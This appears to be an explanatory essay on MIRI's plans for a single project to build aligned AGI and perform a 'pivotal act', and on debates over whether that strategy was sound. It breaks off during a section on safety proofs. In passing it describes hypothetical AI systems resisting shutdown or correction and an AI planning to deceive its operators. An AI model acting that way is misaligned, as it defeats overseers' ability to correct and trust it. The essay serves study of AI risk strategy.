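# Was it ever viable to entrust AI alignment to a single project?

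## What the single-project plans were

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. People who worry about such systems mostly worry about alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers or humanity want. From about 2000 to 2020, several of them planned on a single-project strategy, in which one careful, well-resourced project would build AGI before anyone else, make it safe, and use its lead to protect the world from less careful projects.

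If a badly aligned AGI could kill everyone no matter who switched it on, one developer being careful does little good. Every later developer has to be careful too, or somebody has to stop the careless ones. The strategy gives the job of stopping them to whichever project finishes first, on the assumption that nobody else will be able to do it for a while.

Most of these plans came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI never published its plan in full while it still believed in it. The pieces are spread across a technical paper, a reference website, fundraising posts and a document published more than four years after its author wrote it. The aims also changed over time.

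### Friendly AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI described its original goal as reaching smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky treated benevolence as something a designer has to build in, and described the design features and cognitive architecture that he thought would produce a benevolent, or "Friendly", AI. Work on that problem convinced him that the founding assumption was false. Around 2003, by MIRI's own account, the institute turned from speeding AI up to aligning it.

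In these years MIRI hoped for a superintelligence that would act on its own for humanity's good. MIRI later adopted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for such a system, a sovereign, meaning an AGI that acts autonomously in pursuit of long-term goals in the real world. The goal MIRI usually had in mind was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), roughly whatever humanity would want if people knew more, reasoned better and agreed with one another more. A sovereign doesn't take orders, so its makers have to get the goal right before they release it. After that, it works out for itself what is good in the long run and does it. It would also solve the problem of rivals, since a friendly superintelligence that was already running could presumably keep an unfriendly one from getting started.

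Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, believes this was still MIRI's plan around 2013, though people close to MIRI dispute how far it ever meant to do the building itself. Its daily work was more modest. From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mainly tried to create communities and fields of study concerned with threats to humanity's survival and with clear thinking. From 2013, it concentrated on mathematical research, called Agent Foundations, into how to formally describe a reasoning system that is part of the world it reasons about and must also reason about itself.

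### From a sovereign to a task AGI

The target changed in the mid-2010s. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, March 2016) reported that MIRI and related organisations had "recently" become more interested in a less ambitious kind of system. A commenter on Wei Dai's post remembers a deliberate switch around 2016 but is not confident of the date.

The less ambitious system is a task AGI. Yudkowsky set out much of MIRI's thinking on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, where *Task-directed AGI* defines the system as an AGI that follows a series of orders from people. Each order has a limited scope, so the system can complete it with bounded effort and then stop. Yudkowsky's example was an AGI that one could safely ask to paint every car on Earth pink. The hard part is getting it to do only that. It must not paint everything pink to be sure of covering whatever might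 count as a car, build nanomachines that keep copying themselves after the last car is done, or run over people standing between the painter and the car. It needs an abort button that halts the nanomachines along with the AI, and it should ask its users before it acquires new resources or develops new technology.

A task AGI might be easier to build than a sovereign because it can ask its users questions before and during the job, and it needs only as much power as the job demands. Telling it what "cure cancer" means, including that the patients must survive, may also be simpler than giving it a complete account of everything people value. Arbital claims only that the problem might drop from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". In the comments on the article, Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that a sovereign is much harder to build. He gave some probability to the opposite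 case, in which nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything one specifies at all, and going on to build a sovereign adds perhaps one per cent.

The drawback of the change, according to the same article, is that the operators of a task AGI face temptation for as long as they use it, because they choose its tasks. The makers of a sovereign face temptation chiefly during development, before they have any special power.

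Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and Yudkowsky's opponent in that argument, saw another drawback. He wrote that an AI that has to consult people on every medium-term and long-term decision would work at "an incredible disadvantage" to one that could predict their answers. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, recalls in a comment on Wei Dai's post that this troubled MIRI less than it troubled Christiano, because people at MIRI expected the leading project to be so far ahead of its competitors that it could get by with an AI far less efficient than it might have been. The case for a deliberately limited AI therefore depended on a large lead from the start.

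A limited AI also needs a job worth doing, which MIRI called a pivotal act. Arbital's *Pivotal act* reserves the term for actions that make "a large positive difference a billion years later", a strict but vague test. In arguments about MIRI's plans, the term nearly always has a narrower meaning, one action large enough to end the danger that someone else builds an unaligned AGI. The post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* dates the Arbital write-up to 2015 but says its author only began to hear people discuss the term in 2020.

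MIRI's own examples included preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, if only for a time, and uploading human beings, that is, copying their minds into computers and running them at speeds closer to an AI's. Another was to enhance human intelligence until the best enhanced people were plainly cleverer than anyone alive now. The stock illustration, which is more violent, is to build self-replicating nanosystems, release them into the open air, and use them only to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. A wiki entry, also titled *Pivotal act*, records it from one of Yudkowsky's later dialogues. According to Wei Dai, who knew of the task Yudkowsky really had in mind, this example was a stand-in for that task, which Yudkowsky wanted kept secret.

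Taylor also recalls once suggesting at MIRI that a project might use AI to earn billions of dollars. Money would not stop the next project, and Taylor was told that the act had to be much bigger than that "to fix the game board".

Melting every GPU would mean destroying the property of large companies and governments without their consent. Anyone able to do it has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead in power to impose their will on every rival, including states. Some of the other examples look gentler. A project could in principle upload or enhance volunteers without coercing anyone. But such programmes take time, and somebody would still have to hold off other AGI projects while they ran.

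### The strategy of 2017

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017) explains why the matter had come to seem more pressing. Senior staff had concluded that AGI would probably arrive sooner than they had thought, partly because of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the best human Go players without, in MIRI's view, relying on any large new idea. The shift was moderate, and MIRI's researchers still gave a medium-to-high probability to there being no AGI by 2035. But shorter timelines left less time for new organisations to enter the field, which made existing ones matter more. MIRI promised to write up practical guidelines for AGI projects and its thinking on task AGI, and announced that some of its new research would stay private until at least late 2017.

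On 1 December MIRI (2017) published the fullest public statement of the strategy, in a fundraising appeal. MIRI worked backwards from the desired outcome in eight steps, asking at each how it could most plausibly come about, until it reached work that someone could start immediately. In the resulting plan, leading AI researchers first steer deliberately towards designs that people can understand and align. A "strategically adequate" project then gains a technological lead large enough to let it spend substantial time on safety, and its developers can explain what each part of their system is doing and why. They build a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the abilities needed to automate a fairly small set of scientific and engineering tasks. Automating those tasks gives them some technology that ends the acute risk period, the years in which AGI might cause an existential catastrophe. Humanity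 uses the stable period that follows to gather knowledge and improve its judgement, and only then does anyone try to bring about the best possible long-run future.

MIRI had not given up on the sovereign, an AI that would pursue humanity's deepest wishes, but had postponed it until after the stable period. MIRI expected irreversible decisions about the long-run future to go catastrophically wrong if people made them in a hurry, so the first AGI only had to give people more time.

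The statement left open who would build AGI. MIRI thought it might come from anything from a small Silicon Valley startup to a large multinational collaboration. MIRI also said that no project at the time met all its conditions for adequacy.

Some readers mistook the eight steps for MIRI's own work plan. Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* that the steps described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, and that MIRI's own research addressed only how to steer towards alignable designs. Others read "minimal aligned" as "minimally aligned", as if developers could do the least possible safety work and then launch. Bensinger replied that developers should over-engineer for safety and also keep the system's abilities to a minimum, since each ability adds a way to fail. A sound design should still fail safely if the AI turns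 out much smarter than its makers intended.

A reader then asked when the promised explanations would appear, and complained that MIRI had never publicly said why it had put a task AGI ahead of the sovereign. Bensinger answered that some of the topics were sensitive, and that MIRI had repeatedly failed to word its thoughts in a way it was comfortable publishing.

### Six requirements for an adequate project

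In November 2017, Yudkowsky wrote *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* in response to an AI researcher's question about what a good AGI project would need. MIRI published the document in 2022. It graded each requirement by levels. The lowest was "token", and the level a project needed to reach was "adequate".

| Requirement | Token | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | People who oppose the very idea of aligning AGI do not hold legal or practical power over the project | Everyone up to the governing board understands how hard and dangerous alignment is, and the board accepts that technical leaders may stand ready to erase the disks if it tries to open-source the AI |
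| Research closure (keeping ideas, code and models from spreading) | Staff can get away with not publishing, at moderate personal cost | Everyone agrees with closure, and staff see only the information they need |
| Operational security | Random people cannot wander through the building | Major governments cannot quietly steal the code without a special effort; all members pass government-style screening; the code runs in a guarded server room with no outside connection |
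| Commitment to the common good | Leaders do not openly praise dictatorship, and say vague things about sharing the benefits | Leaders commit explicitly to something like CEV in the long run, and in the short run put not harming humanity ahead of whatever seems to them a good idea |
| Alignment mindset | Some people in command vaguely grasp that an AI will not automatically do what the boss wants | A technical lead who can originate deep new safety measures has almost unlimited authority, and the project aims for the least dangerous AGI that can stop the next project from destroying the world |
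| Resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | A two-year lead over everyone else |

The December statement lists the same conditions but splits alignment mindset in two, which makes seven. In his summary, Yudkowsky asked for a lead of a year or more over less cautious competitors, but in the graded version he rated two years as adequate and one year as only "improving".

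The figures come from Yudkowsky's picture of the endgame. He expected that a project would unavoidably spend at least a year with an AGI that it could not yet align well enough to perform even a minimal pivotal act. During that year, anyone who had the code could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and destroy the world. The project's lead therefore depended on staying closed and secure, because a theft of the code would end that lead at once. If several states got the code, each would fear the others, and he thought it very likely that at least one would use it disastrously. Even a leak of ideas would be grave. He guessed that a rival who knew the key lessons could build an unaligned AGI with a tenth of the labour and in less time.

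Yudkowsky cared about the operators' characters because their power might have to last beyond the pivotal act. He imagined that the first task AGI would be too weak to defend anyone against a real superintelligence, so its operators, or some authority like them, would have to watch every other AGI project and keep the power to stop it. The result would be what he called "a central veto authority", with a say over any later use of AGI, including uploading people, enhancing their intelligence or building a CEV sovereign. If those in command opposed such things, he wrote, humanity could lose the whole value of its future. Such control would amount to a decisive strategic advantage, though he did not use that name for it. The need for lasting control also fits poorly with the phrase "pivotal act", which suggests a single action.

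Yudkowsky thought alignment mindset was the hardest requirement to meet, because people who lack it cannot easily tell who has it. He said that, as of 2017, a project would essentially have to trust him or Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, though he did not entirely rule out a project under Christiano. At the other extreme, he imagined a single global Manhattan Project with ten years to spare, which he called "unrealistic".

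The founders of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, similarly hoped that a single lab would build AGI on everyone's behalf, an idea sometimes called a singleton. As Yudkowsky understood it, Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, had been trying to secure an adequate lead before Elon Musk started a fashion for openness and an arms race. Yudkowsky considered DeepMind the obvious candidate on resources, though not yet adequate on the other five counts.

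### Secrecy, and the end of the 2017 research

MIRI's own contribution was meant to be research, and it had more money for this after 2017, with spending rising from about $1.9 million that year to more than $7.4 million in 2020. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), published that November, outlines the new work. The boldest part was a search for entirely new foundations for optimisation to replace gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which present-day neural networks learn. Researchers would design these foundations to be transparent and alignable from the beginning. In a footnote, MIRI says it wanted to find out what it takes to align an AGI for limited tasks, not everything a full CEV sovereign would require.

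Under a policy that MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default", most results would remain internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific gain in safety. The main worry was that a real understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. MIRI compared the possible insights to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors, makes computation safer but not faster, so a discovery like it would not need to be kept secret. Probability theory cannot classify photographs of cats by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that do. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of insight it would find.

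MIRI also adopted the policy because its researchers reported that they shied away from ideas they had not yet checked for danger, and thought more freely in closed rooms and retreats, where everyone knew nothing would get out. MIRI conceded that the policy would make it harder to recruit, raise money, get outside criticism and work with the few other people on the same problems, and it called these drawbacks substantial. Since the findings would have to reach AGI developers eventually, MIRI wanted to be able to choose whom to tell. The possible recipients it named included groups with a strong commitment to security mindset and the common good, which are two of the marks of an adequate project.

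The effort lasted about three years. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (21 December 2020), Soares wrote that the project of finding new foundations had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He could not say whether the fault lay in MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Part of the trouble was that the work was going too slowly, given how soon AGI might come. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and the leadership looked for other plans while remaining pessimistic about most of what the rest of the field proposed. Soares did not say that the strategy around the research had been mistaken, and the argument over that began afterwards.

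### What the plan needed to be true

In its developed form, from 2017 on, the plan depended on six premises.

1. **One project can gain a long lead.** The lead has to be one to two years over less careful competitors. It also has to be wide enough that an AI which its makers have deliberately held back can still do something no rival is able to prevent.
2. **Secrecy holds.** The project keeps its code and its main ideas from other laboratories and from the intelligence services of major states, through at least a year in which a leak could be fatal.
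3. **A limited AI can be aligned within the lead.** Developers find a design that they understand well enough to trust with a narrow but very powerful job, and they find it before the next project catches up.
4. **One act can end the danger.** Some single achievement stops everyone else from building an unaligned AGI, and keeps them stopped for as long as humanity needs to decide what comes next.
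5. **The operators can rightly be trusted with that power.** Those in command would hold a veto over later uses of AGI across the whole world, and nothing in MIRI's six requirements provides for anyone outside the project to remove them.
6. **No route through governments and the public is better.** MIRI later explained that the difficulty of reaching and enforcing an international halt had seemed so obvious that, until 2023, it placed much more hope in a technical answer, in spite of how little technical progress there had been.

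## The view that the plan was reasonable and failed because alignment was too hard

Nate Soares wrote in December 2020 that MIRI's research push had largely failed, but he left open what that meant for the strategy behind it. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave MIRI's answer over the next eighteen months. He thought the attempt had been worth making but failed because nobody knew how to align a sufficiently powerful AI and nobody was on course to find out in time. Of the plan's six premises, he blamed the third, that developers can align a limited AI before competitors catch up.

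### The argument of September 2021

In an online discussion with an invited group in September 2021, which MIRI published that November, Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim". A participant asked whether the trouble was mainly technical or mainly social. "Technical difficulties," he answered. He said everybody would still die even if the social situation improved vastly. In his view, a handful of coordinated projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone three months or two years later, and neither could a handful of major governments, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

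Another participant helped to draw out the reasoning, which has four steps.

1. Once one developer can build AGI, the next is less than two years behind.
2. To stop that next developer, the first needs an AI that can do something enormous. Yudkowsky's example was designing complete nanosystems, machines built at the scale of molecules.
3. Aligning an AI that powerful takes longer than the lead, even for a project that already knows how to build an unaligned one.
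4. So a developer who doesn't worry about safety builds an unaligned AGI before the careful project has anything to stop it with.

The plan works only if the project can solve alignment before its lead runs out. Yudkowsky put the lead somewhere between three months and two years, and thought alignment would take much longer. In his debate with Ngo the same month, he called a window of that length the best case, one in which people had already resolved many other social difficulties.

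He also sketched a scenario in which DeepMind gets AGI first. Unless China or France steals the code at once and runs it at higher power, somebody else gets there about a year later. If that is Anthropic, another AI company, it might hold back as well. Within two years, though, the technology starts to reach Facebook's AI researchers, home hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal copies from one another, and Yudkowsky could not see how the world survives past that point. A participant suggested that nobody wants an unaligned AGI, so it might be enough to make people see the danger. Yudkowsky replied that many developers would happily build one because they would find it exciting or profitable and wouldn't expect it to destroy anything.

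One person in the room objected that this sounded like a coordination failure on the largest scale, since humanity as a whole could decline to build the AI. Yudkowsky said he hadn't been considering a humanity with a "collective telepathic hivemind". He had written fiction about a world that halted progress in its computing industry and made powerful computers only at one hidden base, but he thought Earth would never do that. He considered the problem technical at any level of coordination he found remotely plausible.

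His answer is consistent, but his use of the word "technical" assumes a political forecast. Either a longer L or a shorter T would rescue the plan. Yudkowsky treated L as nearly fixed because he knew of no way to hold back the next competitor for more than a couple of years, and he doubted that public fear of AI would help. Someone who believed that states could hold everyone back for thirty years could accept everything he said about alignment and still blame politics for the plan's failure.

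### Why alignment would take longer than the lead

Much of the discussion concerned the third step. People can safely use an AI whose work they can check, but in Yudkowsky's view no such AI is powerful enough to stop other projects. An AI that designs nanosystems might be, but nobody can reliably tell from a DNA sequence what the resulting proteins will build, so the operators would have to trust the system before using its designs. They would also have to train it while it was too weak for its mistakes to kill anyone, then rely on that training once it was powerful enough that a mistake could kill everyone.

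MIRI's summaries of the debates with Richard Ngo, a less pessimistic AI researcher, contain a further reason. Yudkowsky argued that every pivotal act likely to work needs a system that searches through possible courses of events and selects the ones that score best. Soares compared such a system to a laser that has to hit a small, distant target, refocusing when there is fog and changing direction when there are mirrors. People who try to shut the AI down or change its aims interfere with its plan much as fog and mirrors interfere with the beam. The designers therefore want a system that corrects for every kind of interference except their own, which Soares thought was a very unnatural thing to ask for.

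To get around the difficulty, one participant in the chatroom proposed building nanosystems "the hard way", using AI only to speed up steps that people already know how to check. Yudkowsky first objected that this would be too slow. He expected the method to arrive fifty years of ordinary research time after China had ended the world with code stolen from DeepMind. Another participant, Steve Omohundro, wanted a rule that no AI may run without a mathematical proof that it will stay within safe limits. Yudkowsky asked what such a theorem would state. He said one can prove a bound on the rounding errors in a neural network's arithmetic, but those errors were not the lethal danger.

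The exchange about the hard way is revealing because a slow method fails only if L is short. By Yudkowsky's account, the plan also lacked the secrecy it required, an obstacle that has little to do with alignment theory. He had a few ideas he would have liked to test, but the tests needed a sizeable machine-learning project run in secret by trustworthy people, and as far as he could see nobody had one. He thought any future breakthrough would probably need such a project too.

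### Why the first project could not settle for something safe

In June 2022, Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", a long numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Much of it is about how AI systems learn, but the opening items are about strategy and explain why he thought a careful project could not build something harmless and stop there.

Yudkowsky estimated that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it as well. Chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so a developer needs a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power to do it. If every large developer holds back, that only delays the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely worldwide. Building a weak AI doesn't remove the deadline either. Yudkowsky wrote that a sponge is very safe, but building one will not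 prevent Facebook's researchers from destroying the world six months later. One developer therefore has to use AGI for a pivotal act while only a few have it.

Many people have hoped for a weak pivotal act, one that would stop every other project but require so little capability that the AI performing it could not be dangerous. Yudkowsky argued that if people can already perform such an act, they should do it now rather than wait for AGI. If they can't, because others of about the same ability stand in their way, the AI must find a method its makers could not have found. An AI that can do that can't be assumed safe merely because it is weak. He added that people had searched for such an act without finding one.

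The dilemma is a strong objection to relying on any single act, but a weaker one to relying on a long series of smaller contributions from many aligned systems, which is how Paul Christiano expected the danger to shrink.

If Yudkowsky is right, the careful project has to run a dangerous system deliberately, and the system has to work the first time. Developers can learn a good deal from weaker systems, whose failures people survive, but nobody would be left to learn from a failure that kills everyone. The project would have a deadline and only one try. Yudkowsky thought that either constraint alone would be a terrible challenge by historical standards, even with unlimited retries before the deadline or unlimited time for the single try.

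He thought alignment was possible, but too hard for people who have a couple of years and cannot try again. He guessed that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He would even accept an AGI that performed its task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, between the chatroom discussion and "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky announced that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, so people should aim to help it die with slightly more dignity. Readers could not tell how much of the post was an April Fool's joke. MIRI staff later explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that the only jokes were the title and a closing answer that pretended the rest was a joke. Yudkowsky's pessimism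 was serious, but MIRI had not given up, and not everyone there was as pessimistic as he was. In a survey about a year earlier, five of its researchers had put the risk at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent.

Yudkowsky defined dignity as a gain in the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. Suppose the odds are 1:999, a 0.1 per cent chance. A project that moves them to 2:998 raises the chance to 0.2 per cent, which may seem too small a gain to devote a career to, but it raises the base-2 logarithm of the odds from about −9.96 to about −8.96, a gain of one bit. Moving from even odds to 2:1 is also worth one bit, although it raises the chance of survival by almost 17 percentage points. Ten doublings, worth ten bits, would take the odds from 1:999 to 1024:999, slightly better than even.

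Measuring progress in log odds does not change which of two plans is better, because anything that raises the probability of survival also raises its log odds. Yudkowsky wanted the measure for its effect on people. Someone who sees the probability of survival move only from roughly zero to roughly zero may give up. Or they may start to assume that some unpleasant fact is false, because everyone is doomed if it is true. Yudkowsky thought a person could safely make at most one such assumption, but that in practice people make one after another until they are planning for a world that doesn't exist. He preferred them to keep planning for the real world and be ready if his picture of AI turned out to be wrong in some helpful way.

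In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Jeffrey Ladish accepted the strategy but rejected the slogan, which made him think of a terminally ill patient. He took his alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a player who is losing badly works out which cards could still win the game, the "outs", and plays as if one of them will come. Several commenters objected that people working on AI, unlike card players, can't know what their outs are. Someone who wrongly believes that only one out is left may take reckless action to reach it, and it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem. Ladish agreed that finding outs was very hard and said he currently knew of none, so he disagreed with Yudkowsky much more about morale than about the odds.

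Yudkowsky's post also bears on whether the original plan was sensible. He wrote that he had worked hardest when humanity's chances seemed to be around 50 per cent, and that he did not regret it. Soares had been gloomier. In 2014 a newspaper reported that he gave only a 5 per cent chance that people would build sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate rose to double figures after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the cooperative spirit impressed him, and later fell again. With everyone's life at stake, a serious attempt makes sense at any of these figures, but they don't show that a single project was the best attempt.

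### A very bad plan with worse alternatives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, took up that comparison in 2025 in the comments on Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. He said that about a quarter of what he wrote was devil's advocacy, and that he had not been around when MIRI made its plans. As he understood it, the case for building a Friendly AI had always been that "This is a very bad plan, but every other possible plan is even worse." If so, critics have to compare the plan with a specific alternative, because listing its faults does not refute the case for it.

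As an alternative, Dai had proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more exceptionally intelligent people, and delaying serious work on AI until they had grown up. Byrnes was not convinced, because most of today's geniuses don't work on alignment and he thought they had done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI. He thought more geniuses would probably speed everything up, so humanity would reach the same end sooner. He also doubted that a world in which nobody builds superintelligence was achievable. In his view, AGI mainly needs ideas, people are already making progress on them, and someone will eventually finish. He expected a more democratic international project to have most of MIRI's faults and probably to end worse.

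Byrnes's defence depends on his forecasts about the alternatives, and other defenders of MIRI don't share all of them. Oliver Habryka, who knows many of MIRI's researchers well, wrote in the same discussion that enhancing human intelligence now looks like a much better bet than building a Friendly AI did. He defended MIRI partly on the grounds that Yudkowsky had never claimed to be sure. Yudkowsky had said in an early paper that he was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancing people, and that he might change jobs if a better method turned up. Habryka also argued that MIRI stopped when its research failed, as the researcher Carl Shulman had hoped a small team would. Fourteen years earlier, Shulman had predicted that such a team would hold itself to very high standards of proof, and had written that a main reason for having one was that it could abandon any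 design it couldn't show was safe. Habryka thought MIRI had done this after its years of confidential work.

Another commenter described the policy behind this as trying to solve alignment, using the solution to end the danger if one was found, and building nothing if not. Dai replied that people were lucky Yudkowsky's ideas had missed by a wide margin. If they had almost worked, Dai thought MIRI itself would have had a high chance of destroying the world.

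MIRI deserves credit for saying publicly that its research had failed, which few organisations do. But it stopped when stopping was easiest, with no AGI to switch off and no rival a few months behind it. In "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky imagined the managers of a leading project being warned that their AI may be planning to deceive them. They carry on, partly because the warning is uncertain and partly because other projects are close behind. A single project following MIRI's plan would have reached the same decision under the same pressure, when stopping mattered most.

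### What one group's failure can show

MIRI's verdict also depends on treating its own lack of success as evidence that alignment is hard. Christiano disputed this inference in his reply to "AGI Ruin". He thought Yudkowsky's confidence came largely from his own experience working on alignment. Christiano argued that society had put very little effort into the subject, and that MIRI would probably make little progress on most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely. MIRI had failed to find a coherent mathematical account of corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, but Christiano considered this weak evidence that corrigibility is unworkable. He concluded that people mostly do not know how hard alignment is, and that it may well be very hard.

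A commenter on MIRI's January 2024 strategy update made a similar point, estimating that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The commenter compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted, and whose problem looked hopeless until Einstein dropped that assumption. Ngo had told Yudkowsky in 2021 that, on some of the most important variables, the previous decade's evidence suggested an easier problem.

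MIRI's defenders reply that failed attempts can teach people why something is hard. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which sets out to explain MIRI's confidence, points to the technical intuitions that MIRI's researchers gained. It also grants that readers are right to be wary of such certainty about something that has never happened, unless someone addresses their doubts directly. Such intuitions are hard for outsiders to check, and MIRI's policy of keeping results private made checking them harder. Even Soares had been unable to say why the 2017 to 2020 research failed.

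Christiano is right on the narrow point that one small team's failure to find new foundations for AI is weak evidence of what a large field could do with more time, or with the neural networks that developers actually use. Yudkowsky's stronger argument, about deadlines and first tries, doesn't depend on MIRI's record.

But MIRI's failure counts against the plan, because the plan required one project to solve alignment within a year or two of lead time. A problem that would take thousands of researchers twenty years is solvable, but not by one project in that time. If alignment is that hard, it would be odd to call the plan sound and blame its failure on the difficulty of the problem, since the plan gave the problem to a group too small to solve it.

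### MIRI's change of course

MIRI changed direction in 2023 and explained why in the 2024 update. It put policy and communications ahead of research, and made an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI its main aim. One reason was that it had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In a poll that autumn, most of its researchers forecast when AGI would arrive, and the median was nine years away.

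The other reason was that policymakers and the public took arguments about the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI even signed a statement that called reducing that risk a global priority. Some of MIRI's staff disagreed with its new priorities. One of them, Lisa Thiergart, argued that research remained MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. Soares and Yudkowsky, by contrast, now believed that humanity should not attempt alignment at all until it had made people smarter, which is close to what Dai had been telling them for years.

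The second reason concerns coordination, not how hard alignment is. In 2021, Yudkowsky called the problem technical because he could not imagine enough coordination to extend the deadline. By 2024, MIRI was putting most of its effort into extending it. MIRI argued that policy work was very unlikely to save anyone, but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. Byrnes later defended the old strategy in much the same way.

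## The view that the plan was wrong even if alignment had been easy

Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, written in late 2025, argues that people knew enough in 2013 to see that MIRI's plan was bad, and that the plan would have been bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy. Dai was rebutting the defence that the plan failed only because alignment was too hard, so nobody could have known it would fail until somebody tried. He accepts that the difficulty of alignment was MIRI's main reason for changing course.

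### Dai's five arguments

An AI that acts on its own for humanity's good needs some account of what "good" means, so its makers have to take a position in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. Dai first complains that MIRI was "rolling their own metaethics", much as careless programmers invent their own encryption. Yudkowsky had worked out a theory himself and, in Dai's view, trusted it far too much. Dai thinks it unwise for anyone to solve such problems against a deadline and build the answer into an AI, especially if most professional philosophers think the answer is wrong.

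A commenter asked what Dai would say to someone who considers academic philosophy too broken for its majority opinion to count, but acknowledged that showing everyone else to be wrong doesn't show that you are right. The history of philosophy is also discouraging. According to *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*, philosophers have taken many steps in the right direction but have fully solved almost no significant problem. Dai cited Bayesian decision theory, a mathematical account of rational choice, and Solomonoff induction, a formal theory of prediction, which both looked very good until people found that they were incomplete.

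This argument applies mainly to a sovereign. Dai concedes that it is weaker against a task AGI, which can postpone most questions about what is good, though even a task AGI would depend on some philosophy, such as a theory of how an agent should make decisions.

Dai also thinks a small team had little chance of finding all the flaws he calls illegible safety problems in time. These are flaws that are hard to notice or hard to explain to the people who decide whether to launch.

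Two more arguments are about power. If everything else had gone well, a small group would at some point have been able to alter or destroy the world. Most people would not have trusted MIRI or any similar group to carry out the plan if they had known of it, so MIRI would have had to break widely held ethical rules. Easy alignment makes both problems worse, because an AI that reliably does what its operators want gives them all of its power.

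Finally, Dai argues that the plan predictably drew others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, into the race and left people who wanted to pause AI struggling for attention and money.

### Whether a careful team could ever launch

The argument about hidden problems leads to a dilemma. Suppose alignment is easy and a small team has a design that would work. The team still has to decide whether to switch the design on, and Dai thinks the team could never have good enough grounds for believing it safe. A cautious team would realise this and never launch, which makes the plan pointless, while a team that launched anyway would be reckless, even if the design turned out to be safe.

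The plan was supposed to stop less careful developers, and a cautious team that never launches can't do that, though its research might still be useful to others. Yudkowsky did have some experience of abandoning his own ideas. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he describes looking back in late 2002 at his 1997 AI proposals and realising what they would actually have done.

The charge of recklessness is easier to answer, because it depends on what happens if the team holds back. Let *p* be the chance that humanity survives if the team launches, and *q* the chance if it doesn't. Launching improves humanity's chances whenever *p* is greater than *q*, even if both are small. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that *p* was very small. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* reproduces his critique, in which he puts the chance of a disastrous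 outcome above 90 per cent even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people have checked MIRI's argument for a design. Someone replied that an unfriendly AI was almost certain without a serious attempt at a Friendly one. If *p* is 8 per cent and *q* is 1 per cent, for example, the team should launch.

Dai answers that people tend to think of themselves as good and careful, and of others as evil and reckless. A team with this bias overestimates *p* and underestimates *q*, and both mistakes make it more likely to launch.

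Comparing *p* with *q* also treats every failure as equally bad. Several people who discussed Karnofsky's critique worried about an AI that almost shares human values and keeps people alive in conditions worse than extinction. One thought the easiest way to build one would be to try to build a Friendly AI and get a sign wrong. In an October 2013 meeting, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wanted to know how many such AIs lie close to Friendly ones in the space of possible designs. He expected to learn the answer by trying to build the systems, not through armchair philosophy. If near misses like these are common, a team might be right to hold back even when launching offers the better chance of survival.

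### Proofs that failed

MIRI hoped that mathematical proof could give a team more confidence than testing. At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky said he didn't trust testing alone, because ten thousand successful trials in simulation show little about the first trial in the real world, where a superintelligent system would face conditions that no simulation had included. He doubted that statistical tests could give even 90 per cent confidence, and he wanted several more nines than that.

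Dai, who had published an attack on the secure connection protocol SSH2, didn't trust proofs either. In a comment quoted in Karnofsky's critique, he worried that a team would prove a design safe and then discover that the proof was wrong, or that they had proved the wrong thing. Cryptographers still made both mistakes after decades of practice. Dai expected proofs about AGI to be more error-prone, probably much more so, and he expected that researchers wouldn't have decades to improve their methods.

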